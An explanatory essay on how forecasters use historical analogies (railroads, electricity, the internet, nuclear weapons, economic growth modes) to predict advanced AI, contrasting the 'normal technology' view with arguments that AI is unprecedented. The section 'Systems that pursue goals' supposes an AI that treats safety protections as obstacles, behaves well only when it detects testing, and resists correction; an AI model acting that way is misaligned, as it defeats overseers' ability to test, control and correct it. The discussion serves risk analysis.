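# Historical Analogies and Single-Path Forecasts in Predicting Advanced AI

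## How forecasters use the past to judge AI

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach certain abilities, how fast people will adopt them, and how they will affect work, war and government. The systems that most concern forecasters do not exist yet, so forecasters commonly reason from past technologies, above all electricity, the internet and nuclear weapons. Many then present the result as a single story of what will happen. In the 1960s, a group of American historians used government money to try to make reasoning by historical analogy systematic.

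### From the railroad to the rocket

In April 1962, NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society, a grant to study the long-range effects of space exploration on American life. According to the Academy's *Space Exploration and Society*, the researchers were to look for both intended and unintended consequences, and for ways to anticipate them. The historian Jonathan Coopersmith (2008) recounts in *Remembering the Space Age* that the project began with $181,000 and a two-year plan but took four years.

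The academy's committee wanted a past invention that could show in advance what spaceflight might do to society, and it chose the railroad. Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recruited the contributors, including some of the foremost historians of technology, business and economics. The plan called for eight papers, each tracing the railroad's effect in one area and then considering the possible effect of spaceflight in a similar area. The book appeared in 1965 as *The Railroad and the Space Program: An Exploration in Historical Analogy*.

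The contributors wrote well about railroads but said little about space, adding at most a few paragraphs on it at the end. One reviewer, the economist Kenneth Boulding, said these paragraphs reminded him of the ritual bows to Marxism-Leninism in otherwise sensible Russian books. Thomas Cochran, who wrote on the railroad's social effects, included no such paragraphs. The budget was too small to bring the contributors together.

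Robert Fogel, an economic historian who later won a Nobel prize, based his forecast on a difference between railroads and spaceflight. He argued that the railroad had mainly cut the cost of things people were already doing, and that they had other means of transport, whereas there was no other way into space. He therefore expected the space programme's most important product to be knowledge that people could gain only by going there, and he doubted that it would revolutionise transport or produce great inventions for use on Earth. Coopersmith calls this the most accurate prediction in the book and the most ignored, since NASA in its first decade put about half of the $35 million it spent on impact studies into tracking and promoting the transfer of space technology to civilian use. Fogel wrongly assumed that supersonic airliners were on their way and would leave rockets little advantage for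 travel between two points on Earth. That mistake came from trusting the expectations of his day about aircraft, not from the railroad analogy.

In his essay on method, Mazlish wrote that an analogy was useful only if it allowed for continuing trends and compared whole systems, with their many relations, instead of one feature of each. It also had to rest on detailed empirical study and on as large and fair a sample as the historian could get. Some events happen only once and permanently change what people notice, and he suspected that this problem might be insurmountable. The railroad changed people's sense of time and distance, so later advances in speed seemed less new to them. A later case therefore does not repeat the first under the same conditions. He also warned that analogies tend to become myths, which then easily become models.

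He ended with five generalisations. Every large social invention is part of a complex and has complex results. There is usually more than one technical route to an economic goal. An invention will help some areas and harm others, its effects differ between stages of its development, and a country's "style" shapes both how it emerges and what effects it has. Coopersmith thinks these generalisations have held up, though people often ignore them. They are cautions, and forecasters can't derive a date or a quantity from them.

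Mazlish asked in his preface whether the railroad could work as a "device of anticipation" for space. Four decades later, Coopersmith answers that the case failed or, at best, remains "not proven". He judges the book useless to policymakers because it offered them no conclusions or lessons. He also wonders whether the committee picked the wrong comparison, and whether NASA would have learned more from the exploration of the oceans or the Arctic. The project's most influential book was *Social Indicators* (1966), which proposed ways of measuring social change as it happens.

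### The vocabulary of comparison

An *analogy* is an inference that two things alike in some known ways will also be alike in another. Railroads and space programmes both required vast engineering works and new methods of management, and the academy's committee hoped to infer from this that they would also change society in similar ways.

A forecaster who has more than one past case can count outcomes instead. The *reference class* is the group of past cases to which the forecaster assigns the new case, and the *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within that group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven of ten earlier technologies took more than thirty years to raise a country's productivity noticeably. The base rate for a slow effect is then 70 percent, and a forecaster who knew nothing else about the eleventh technology would start from that figure. The hard part is choosing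 the reference class, which is also the issue in Coopersmith's question about the Arctic. Deciding that the eleventh technology belongs with the ten is itself an analogy.

The class AI forecasters use most is *general-purpose technologies*, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) lists examples from the work of economic historians, including steam power, factories, railroads, electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, the computer and the internet. Such technologies tend to raise productivity late, after people have made many complementary inventions. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into use, including the changes people and organisations must make to use it, and it can lag far behind the invention.

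*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider the term poorly defined, and forecasters define it differently, so a predicted date for AGI is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the forecaster counted and how well the system had to do them. *Transformative AI* is AI that affects society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, a definition that goes back to the American grant-maker Holden Karnofsky in 2016. Because this definition depends on AI's effect on society rather than on its abilities, a system could be transformative without reaching human-level ability in every area. AGI could also exist for some time without transforming society much, if people are slow to adopt it.

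Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish between sizes of change in a way that shows how high a bar Karnofsky set. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and relations between states, but most scholars do not count them as a general-purpose technology because their uses are so narrow. Electricity altered daily life and most industries. Neither, on its own, changed the nature of civilisation as the move to farming did, or changed long-run trends in wealth and health as the industrial revolution did. Someone who says that AI will be "like electricity" is therefore making a smaller claim than someone who expects transformative AI, though both may use the word "transform". Forecasters also cannot get a useful base rate from production revolutions, because there have been only two, compared with perhaps a dozen or two general-purpose technologies, depending on who compiles the list.

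A *trajectory* is a course that AI development and its effects could take. A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, with or without a stated probability. A *scenario set* is a group of deliberately different scenarios meant to be used together. A *single-path forecast* describes one trajectory, even if its authors think others are possible. *Signposts* are observable events or measurements, named in advance, that would make one trajectory more likely than another.

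### The likeliest year and the median year

When a forecaster gives a date, it matters whether that date is the *mode*, the most likely value, or the *median*, the value with equal probability on either side. The two coincide in a symmetrical distribution such as a bell curve, but distributions of arrival dates are rarely symmetrical, because nothing can arrive before today, while delays can continue almost indefinitely. The table gives an invented example of one forecaster's probabilities for the year an AI milestone is first reached.

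| Year | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 10% | 27% |
| 2030 | 8% | 35% |
| 2031 | 7% | 42% |
| 2032 | 6% | 48% |
| 2033 | 5% | 53% |
| Later, or never | 47% | 100% |

If no single year after 2033 gets more than 4 percent, the mode is 2028, since every other year has less than 12 percent. The median is 2033, the year in which the running total passes 50 percent. The forecaster can therefore truthfully call 2028 the most likely year while putting an 83 percent chance on the milestone coming later or never. A reader who hears only "2028 is the most likely year" will probably think the forecast is much more confident than it is.

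A condition that is easy to overlook can also change the median. Suppose 20 of the 47 points in the last row stand for "never". A forecaster who reports a median *given that the milestone arrives at all* counts only the other 80 points. Half of those is 40, so the forecaster reports 2031, which is two years earlier than the median without the condition, even though the underlying beliefs are the same.

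The gap between mode and median affects stories as well as dates. A writer telling only one story will naturally choose the most likely one, and if the probabilities have a long tail of later dates, events in that story will happen earlier than the writer's median forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors were in roughly this position with *AI 2027*, a detailed story they published in 2025.

### Electricity, the internet and the bomb

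Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, is the best-known user of the electricity comparison; Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite him for it. Taken in full, the comparison implies that AI will spread slowly through the economy, because factory owners took decades to rebuild their plants around electric motors. Many firms and utilities would control it under ordinary regulation. Its dangers would resemble shocks and fires, which engineers learned to reduce with fuses and codes, and would not include AI systems pursuing their own aims. People who make the comparison do not always mean all of this. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, was talking about AI's importance when he said in 2020 that it was more profound than fire or electricity, and one can agree with him without expecting it to spread slowly.

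Comparing AI to the internet suggests a faster pace. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in *The Age of AI Has Begun* (2023) that the development of AI was as fundamental as the creation of the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. AI services run over existing networks and devices, so adoption doesn't have to wait for new infrastructure. On this comparison, a few private companies expand across borders while legislators catch up. The harms to fear are fraud, surveillance and concentrated corporate power, which are serious but arrive piecemeal and leave time to respond.

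The analogy with nuclear weapons leads to a different forecast. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of the AI company OpenAI suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The comparison implies a threshold, with only a few years between a world without the weapon and a world with it. It also implies that few actors have the means to build the technology and that inspectors can find those means, as they can find enrichment plants. A single use could be a catastrophe, so people cannot rely on trial and error to learn. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that the change is practically irreversible, since people cannot unlearn how to build the bomb.

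Each comparison combines claims about speed, control and danger, but AI may fit a comparison in one of these respects and not in the others. For example, AI might take thirty years to reach most offices but give one government a decisive military advantage well before then. In that case, evidence that companies are adopting AI slowly would support the electricity comparison on speed but wouldn't help forecasters judge the danger. Mazlish's advice to compare whole systems applies here, as does Fogel's practice of asking where the similarity ends.

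### Which past, and how many futures

Forecasters disagree about which past events, if any, are a guide to AI, and about how many futures a forecast should show. These questions are separate, because someone who expects AI to follow the same path as electricity can present a forecast as one story or as a range of probabilities, and so can someone who thinks AI has no precedent.

Some forecasters hold that AI is a general-purpose technology and will spread through the economy as fast as people and institutions can change, as electricity and the internet did. Others hold that advanced AI has no technological precedent, chiefly because of a possible *research feedback loop*, in which AI systems do AI research and progress in AI speeds up further progress. A third group holds that every comparison fits AI in some respects and fails in others, so no forecast should rest on a single one.

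Forecasters disagree about how many futures to describe. Some defend a single detailed story, arguing that working out one trajectory step by step exposes gaps and gives critics specific claims to challenge. Scenario planners prefer several contrasting scenarios because decision-makers need plans that work in more than one future. Others want forecasters to assign explicit probabilities to several trajectories, so that readers can see how likely the forecaster thinks each one is and later judge the forecast against what happened.

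## The case that AI will spread like electricity and the internet

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes one of the fullest arguments that AI will follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. The essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and because they expect its effects to depend on what people and institutions do with it. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean minor. They present their forecast as a median outcome and give no probabilities.

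### Four stages between a method and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. *Invention* produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. People then begin to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to fit them. When Narayanan presented the essay at a World Bank conference, he gave an example and a measure for each stage.

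| Stage | Example | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

On this view, forecasters go wrong when they mistake progress on tests for progress in doing real work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering exam questions.

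The invention of new AI methods also has limits. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the approach that now dominates the field. Hardware and cost have held methods back too. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if researchers could speed up the development of methods at will.

The gap between ability and reliability slows innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because crashes are dangerous and developers could expand the range of conditions only a little each round. Even where safety is not at stake, developers may have to learn sector by sector, and firm by firm for complex tasks, because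 much of what an organisation knows is not written down.

Early users have to learn what a product is good for and where it fails, which can be hard to tell from tests. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it drew on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of prediction in consequential decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They expect regulators and the fear of errors to keep adoption slow in such areas.

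Adaptation is the slowest stage and the hardest to forecast, because it often needs many parties to agree. The September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

### Why factories took forty years to profit from electricity

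The main historical evidence comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, in which the economist Paul David (1990) used the precedent of the dynamo, or electric generator, to try to explain why computers had spread without a visible rise in productivity. In 1899, electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories, and 3 percent of homes had electric light. Each figure took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent. Thomas Edison had begun selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machines a year later, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

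Devine's account of the factory floor explains much of the delay. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even when workers were using only a few machines, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

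The first manufacturers to buy electric motors used them to turn their existing shafts. In the 1890s, the owners of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in the basement near the old engines and belted them to pulleys on the shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms, and the mill's layout stayed the same. Manufacturers later split their machines into groups, each with a motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave every machine its own motor.

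Only that last step, which engineers called unit drive, let them arrange machines freely. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the plants that followed, which had a single storey and lighter walls. Machines stood in the order in which materials moved, and a plant could keep running while engineers altered one department. Owners had been slow to adopt unit drive because it did not pay to scrap a steam-era plant that still worked. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms after 1914–1917, and in the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants that they could design around it.

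The table combines the shares of electric power with productivity indexes that Devine took from the economist John Kendrick, in which 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Electricity grew from almost nothing to half of factory power over twenty years, during which output per hour rose by 28 percent, compared with 72 percent over the next ten years. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

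David and Wright give equal attention to another common cause besides electricity, the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other. However, *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina manufacturers, points out that economists have had little data on what happened inside individual factories because the original census returns no longer exist.

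Forecasters should therefore be wary of treating the forty-year delay as a property of general-purpose technologies. It depended on the price of power, the age of the existing plants and the cost of labour, all of which could have been different. The more transferable lesson is that a new technology pays off fully only after its users have rebuilt their work around it. In *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of his argument, David said that the analogy between computers and dynamos would have many limitations if taken literally.

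Steam and the internet offer some support for the same mechanism. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam noticeably raised British productivity only after 1830, as the International Monetary Fund recounted in 2025, partly because the sectors using it were at first too small a part of the economy to matter. Narayanan observes that the internet now mediates most knowledge work, which would have sounded crazy at the beginning. Over a few decades, it devastated some professions and helped people in most others do their jobs, with only small effects on productivity. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good comparison for AI but points out that the productivity boom from information technology came late and faded disappointingly early.

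### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a theory of how this kind of delay appears in productivity statistics, called the *productivity J-curve*. Statisticians calculate productivity by dividing measured output by measured inputs. But a firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to invest in what economists call *intangibles*, such as retraining, new procedures and reorganised data, which statisticians mostly do not count.

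Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year. It buys an AI system and assigns 10 people to spend two years redesigning how everyone works. The other 90 make 90 units a year, so measured output per worker falls from 1.00 to 0.90, even though the ten are building something valuable. In the third year, the ten return to production and the firm makes 120 units, so measured output per worker rises to 1.20.

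The first figure is too low because the statistics don't count the redesign as part of the firm's output. The second makes the firm look more efficient than it is, because part of the gain is a return on the redesign, which no one has recorded as capital. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay written after David's death, describes the dip without the mathematics, saying that an innovation may even seem to hurt productivity growth while businesses are still learning and investing.

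The J-curve explains how a valuable technology can be absent from the statistics for years. But a disappointing technology would also produce a dip, so a forecaster can't tell from an early dip alone whether a climb will follow. It is also easy to see a J-curve where there is none. For example, output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919 and then recovered. Electrification may explain the recovery, but it can't explain most of the fall, because more than half of the fall had happened by 1899, when electric motors still drove less than a twentieth of factory machinery.

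### What the slow forecast leaves open

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, but readers often take them to be predicting that AI itself will stop improving. They noticed a surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed some users, and they call this reaction strange in their guide. In their view, neither a weak release nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether they are right.

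Narayanan and Kapoor still expect large effects. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and keeping them under control, and they compare this shift to the industrial revolution, before which most jobs were manual labour. A change that large might even meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which sets no limit on how long the change may take.

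They do not claim to know what the social effects will be, so they decline to write dated scenarios and advise governments to prepare for surprises instead of relying on predictions. Powerful technologies such as cars and social media changed society in ways that nobody could have worked out from the technology alone. The guide notes that by September 2025, AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots had surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had thought imminent had not happened.

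We also can't infer much about deliberate misuse from slow diffusion. In a May 2026 post, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they base their forecast for jobs on the speed of diffusion, but not their view of misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. For misuse, they consider instead whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and whether society can build up its defences. They left military AI out of the original essay.

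### Why faster AI research would not remove the limits

Unlike dynamos, AI systems might design better versions of themselves, and this feedback loop might seem to undermine the comparison with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI systems might one day improve AI methods without limit, but they think automation is more likely to increase gradually than to take off at a single moment, because AI development already relies heavily on AI. In the guide, they add that researchers were nowhere close to such a loop as of September 2025, though their main argument does not depend on that judgement.

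A better design can remove limits inside an AI system, such as errors in its reasoning, but many other limits lie outside it. A medical AI could propose a thousand drugs overnight, and someone would still have to give them to patients and wait for the results. Economic policies also have to be tried on real people, and societies restrict such experiments because of the harm they can do when they fail. Redesigning the AI does not make patients respond faster or oblige a regulator to approve what it proposes. The authors think that many of these limits ought to stay outside AI systems, where people can control them.

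In a 2026 conference paper, the economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues find that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention", a tool like the microscope that makes research itself more efficient. They regard this as an encouraging sign for the level productivity will eventually reach, but not for how quickly it will get there, because integrating revolutionary technologies has historically taken a long time.

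The argument is strongest for effects that need the cooperation of patients, customers or officials. It is weaker for work that AI systems could do entirely on computers, where an experiment may take minutes and need nobody's permission. Part of AI research is work of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve self-improvement.

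### Software needs no new wires

An electric motor was useless until someone had built a power station, strung wires and installed the machine, but a software company can deliver a new AI model over existing networks to hundreds of millions of people in a day. The model may also be able to do part of the work of integrating itself into a firm, by reading the firm's documents, writing the code that connects its databases and suggesting a better workflow, whereas a motor could not help to redesign a factory. If critics are right to stress these differences, electrification is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

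Narayanan and Kapoor answer the first point by separating availability from use. They write in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion," and that what matters is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. An August 2024 survey, for example, found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up at most 3.5 percent of work hours.

They also argue that AI seems to be spreading faster than it is. People who took up dial-up internet in the 1990s often waited years for computers to become affordable, and by then they had practised at work or at a friend's house. The service was slow and there were few websites, so their skills grew along with the network. A new AI capability, by contrast, reaches everyone at once, and people must decide immediately whether to use it for a given task. Mostly they decide not to. The authors concede that instant delivery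 has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it is still much slower than it feels.

Their answer to the second point is less complete. They say that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion, and they observe that the parts of a job AI speeds up are seldom the bottlenecks. Simple arithmetic supports them. If drafting takes 20 percent of the time needed to get a contract signed, and negotiation, review and waiting for approval take the rest, an AI that drafts instantly shortens the process by a fifth at most.

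But a sufficiently capable AI system could itself do much of the work that slows adoption, such as documenting procedures, connecting old software and training staff. Other barriers require someone to give permission or take responsibility, such as when a regulator has to approve a product or a manager has to answer for a mistake. More capable AI should shrink the first kind of barrier a good deal and the second much less. Electrification offers little help in judging the proportions of the two, because electric motors couldn't reduce either kind themselves.

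The history of factory electrification also suggests how AI could avoid some of the delay. Firms got the full benefit of electricity when they built new plants, but they were slow to do so because the old ones were expensive and still worked. A new company that organises itself around AI from the start has no old plant to replace and, if it sells software or advice, needs little capital. Such companies could take business from established firms well before those firms have adapted. In medicine, banking or aviation, they would still need licences and customers' trust, so the decades-long forecast is more plausible there.

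## The case that advanced AI has no technological precedent

Electricity is a poor guide to AI if AI can do things that no earlier technology could. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, takes this position in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects AI to enter a research feedback loop within two to ten years and to emerge so capable that most arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer apply.

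Every technology is new in some way, so novelty alone doesn't make history useless, and people have often been wrong about technologies they thought were different. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) places this warning in a long line of failed predictions of mental decline, which should make us more sceptical of the next one. The paper adds that anyone who thinks AI breaks the pattern must point to a specific difference. The difference it proposes is that earlier tools stored or transmitted the results of reasoning, whereas AI agents can do the reasoning.

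The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson draws a broader lesson from past false alarms. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he sees the same sequence from the printing press to ChatGPT: a breakthrough provokes wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established firms and suppress experiments. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, questions this kind of reassurance in *Artificial Intelligence and the Lessons of History*. People who reject the comparison with earlier technologies rely mainly on three differences, each of which would undermine a different inference from history: AI could do the research that improves AI, replace human labour in general, and pursue goals.

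### AI that improves AI

How fast dynamos improved depended on how many people worked on the problem and how hard it was. Research also tends to get harder. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, gives the example of infectious disease. In the 1860s, doctors could save many lives by washing their hands and sterilising their instruments, but today researchers have to sequence genomes and package mRNA in tiny droplets of fat. Progress therefore needs more and more researchers to continue at the same rate.

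Raising and training a researcher takes more than twenty years, but a company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers can support. If AI systems could do researchers' work, forecasters could no longer infer the future pace of invention from the past pace, which depended on a slowly growing supply of people.

The same difference weakens the inference from slow diffusion. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, how quickly hospitals or factories adopt AI hardly matters at first. The adopters that matter most are the AI companies, which face little regulation and already know how to use their own systems. Politicians and their staff come next, along with the armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out of their essay. In 2025, the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, a step that *AI 2027* had predicted for late 2026.

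The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the automation of AI research will be continuous, but it points out that a continuous increase can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest. The two sides disagree about how steep the increase will be.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that the twenty years it took to develop self-driving cars reveal a general speed limit. Because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, it thinks the delay shows only how much data current AI systems need, which could improve. A reader of its post objected that people may be reusing abilities that evolved over a very long time, so driving may require more data than a few months of practice provides. Faster learning also would not remove the limits that lie outside AI systems.

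### A substitute for workers in general

Earlier machines took over particular tasks. A power loom could weave but could not keep accounts or look after children, so people who lost their work to machines could in time move to work that machines could not do. If AI could do any job as well as a person and more cheaply, it could also do the new jobs, and this history would not support the optimists' inference that AI will leave people enough to do.

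One possible reply from economics is *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because the better party gains most by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. But the principle does not guarantee a wage people can live on. If an AI system can do an hour of a clerk's work for 50 cents' worth of computing, a firm might still hire clerks, but it would not pay them more than 50 cents an hour. Wages would be higher if computers were so scarce that firms needed all of them for more valuable work.

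In a paper presented at the Hoover Institution, Matthew Lowenstein compares people in a world of superintelligent AI to horses. He argues that neither trade nor competition between AI systems would be likely to protect people, though he accepts that the analogy has limits. One limit is that horses owned nothing and had no say in government, whereas people own the companies that make AI and can tax them. The comparison also shows that someone who rejects the power loom as a precedent may still be reasoning from another historical example.

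The inference about jobs fails only if AI can do nearly everything. If an AI system does 95 percent of a job and a person has to do the rest, the person's part becomes the bottleneck and may become more valuable, as often happened with earlier machines.

Generality could also speed up diffusion, well before AI can do whole jobs. A hospital that wanted the sepsis tool described earlier had to negotiate a contract, connect the tool to its computers and train its staff, whereas a doctor can get a second opinion from a chatbot by typing a question. The AI Futures Project cites one survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It concludes that the most eager users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones.

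Surveys like these count a doctor who asks one question a month as a user, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure hours of use. The AI Futures Project replies that hours can be misleading too, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

### Systems that pursue goals

Engineers have made most technologies safer by studying accidents and adding protections, which works because the same fault behaves the same way the next time. An AI system that pursued a goal might instead treat a protection as an obstacle and look for a way around it, which electricity does not do with a fuse. It might also behave well during tests because it could tell they were tests, so a long record of safe operation would be weaker evidence than it is for a bridge or a boiler. If so, the success of trial and error with cars would not show that it will make AI safe.

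Narayanan and Kapoor think that defences outside the AI model will provide much of the protection. Against phishing, for example, they recommend email filters and secure browsers over attempts to build a model that refuses to write deceptive messages. The AI Futures Project accept that such controls are valuable while AI systems are roughly as capable as people, but they do not think the controls would hold against a hostile system much more capable than its designers. Ordinary computer security rests on the assumptions that your own spam filter is not working against you, that attackers have limited resources, and that the legal order will survive the attack. Spy agencies cannot assume that their own employees are loyal, so they put great effort into checking. The AI Futures Project think spy agencies are the better comparison for AI developers, who therefore have to make sure an AI system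 does not want to harm them, as well as limiting what it can do.

This difference is harder to establish than the other two, because it concerns what an AI system would try to do as well as what it could do. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the background assumptions in writing about existential risk from AI and found that this writing centres on the idea of an autonomous, power-seeking intelligence. An AI system can carry out an assigned task without having lasting aims of its own, and familiar safety methods may work well on such a system. Those methods become unreliable if a system would resist correction.

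If people cannot count on learning from mistakes, they have to decide what to do before they can measure the danger. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) imagines government scientists who tell the head of their agency that a new technology might do enormous harm, but cannot say how likely this is. Tokson argues that policymakers should act on AI's risks now, even though these are hard to quantify.

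### Hanson's growth modes

Forecasters can also compare AI with past changes in the growth of the whole economy rather than with past technologies. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) that the world economy grows at a steady exponential rate for very long periods, with rare shifts to a much faster rate. He fitted this idea to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. In his preferred version of the model, old and new ways of living can compete with or help each other, so some transitions are sharp and others gradual.

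| What was growing | Doubling time | How many times faster than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size of the largest-brained animals | 34 million years | |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 246 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 144 |

Hanson assumes that the next jump will be about as large as one of the earlier ones. The industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. If the next economy is 144 times faster, as industry was compared with farming, it will double every 2.3 weeks. If it is 246 times faster, it will double every 1.3 weeks. A jump as large as the one from brain growth to foraging gives a doubling time of a little over two weeks. An economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks would double nearly 23 times in a year, growing almost seven million times larger. In the final version of the paper, Hanson says only that the evidence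 "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

He has more trouble saying when this might happen. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred under foraging and again under farming. If the industrial economy had ended after the same amount of growth, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996, before he wrote the paper. He gets 2067 or 2075 if he instead counts how many times each economy's own contribution to output doubled while that contribution was the largest.

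Hanson's data, none of which concern AI, suggest that a much faster economy might be possible. AI could be the cause, because computers that replaced most human labour could multiply much faster than people do. Hanson adds that a new growth mode may exist on a small scale long before it noticeably affects the whole economy. If automated companies grew by 50 percent a year, they would add half a percentage point to the economy's growth when they made up 1 percent of it, which is easy to miss, and five points when they made up 10 percent.

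### How much two transitions can show

Only two of Hanson's three jumps are changes from one economy to another. The other starts from the fossil record of animal brains, and he admits that brain growth is not obviously growth in output.

The ancient data are also poor. Hanson took most of his series from the economist Brad DeLong, who estimated ancient output from ancient population, reasoning that most people lived close to subsistence. In *WEEK 2*, notes for a university course, DeLong (2026) still calls his longest-run numbers "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". For the foraging era, Hanson relied on estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Those two numbers alone imply a doubling time of about 221,000 years, very close to the 224,000 in the table. The researchers who produced the 10,000 estimate said that they could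 not reject steady exponential growth, a much weaker claim than having found it. Hanson later called the data on the animal, foraging and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson tried a simpler one that adds four growth modes together, and it fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7 percent. But it splits the move from farming to industry into two smaller steps, which allows the next jump to be small too, with a doubling time as long as four years. In the preferred model, the next doubling time could be as short as nine days. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, the simpler model forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000 and the preferred one forecast 22-fold. The actual increase was 37-fold.

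The 6.3-year doubling time is itself an extrapolation. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and in his preferred model, growth was still accelerating towards the 6.3-year rate. If 15 years is used instead, the industrial economy grew only 61 times faster than the farming economy, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of 13 weeks.

Ben Garfinkel, who researches the long-term effects of AI, examined growth-history arguments in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He focused his criticism on *hyperbolic growth* rather than on Hanson. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to output. If output first doubles in 100 years, the next doublings take 50 years, 25 years and so on, so output becomes infinite after 200 years. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population,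 and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hanson mentions their paper as an infamous warning against taking a model too literally.

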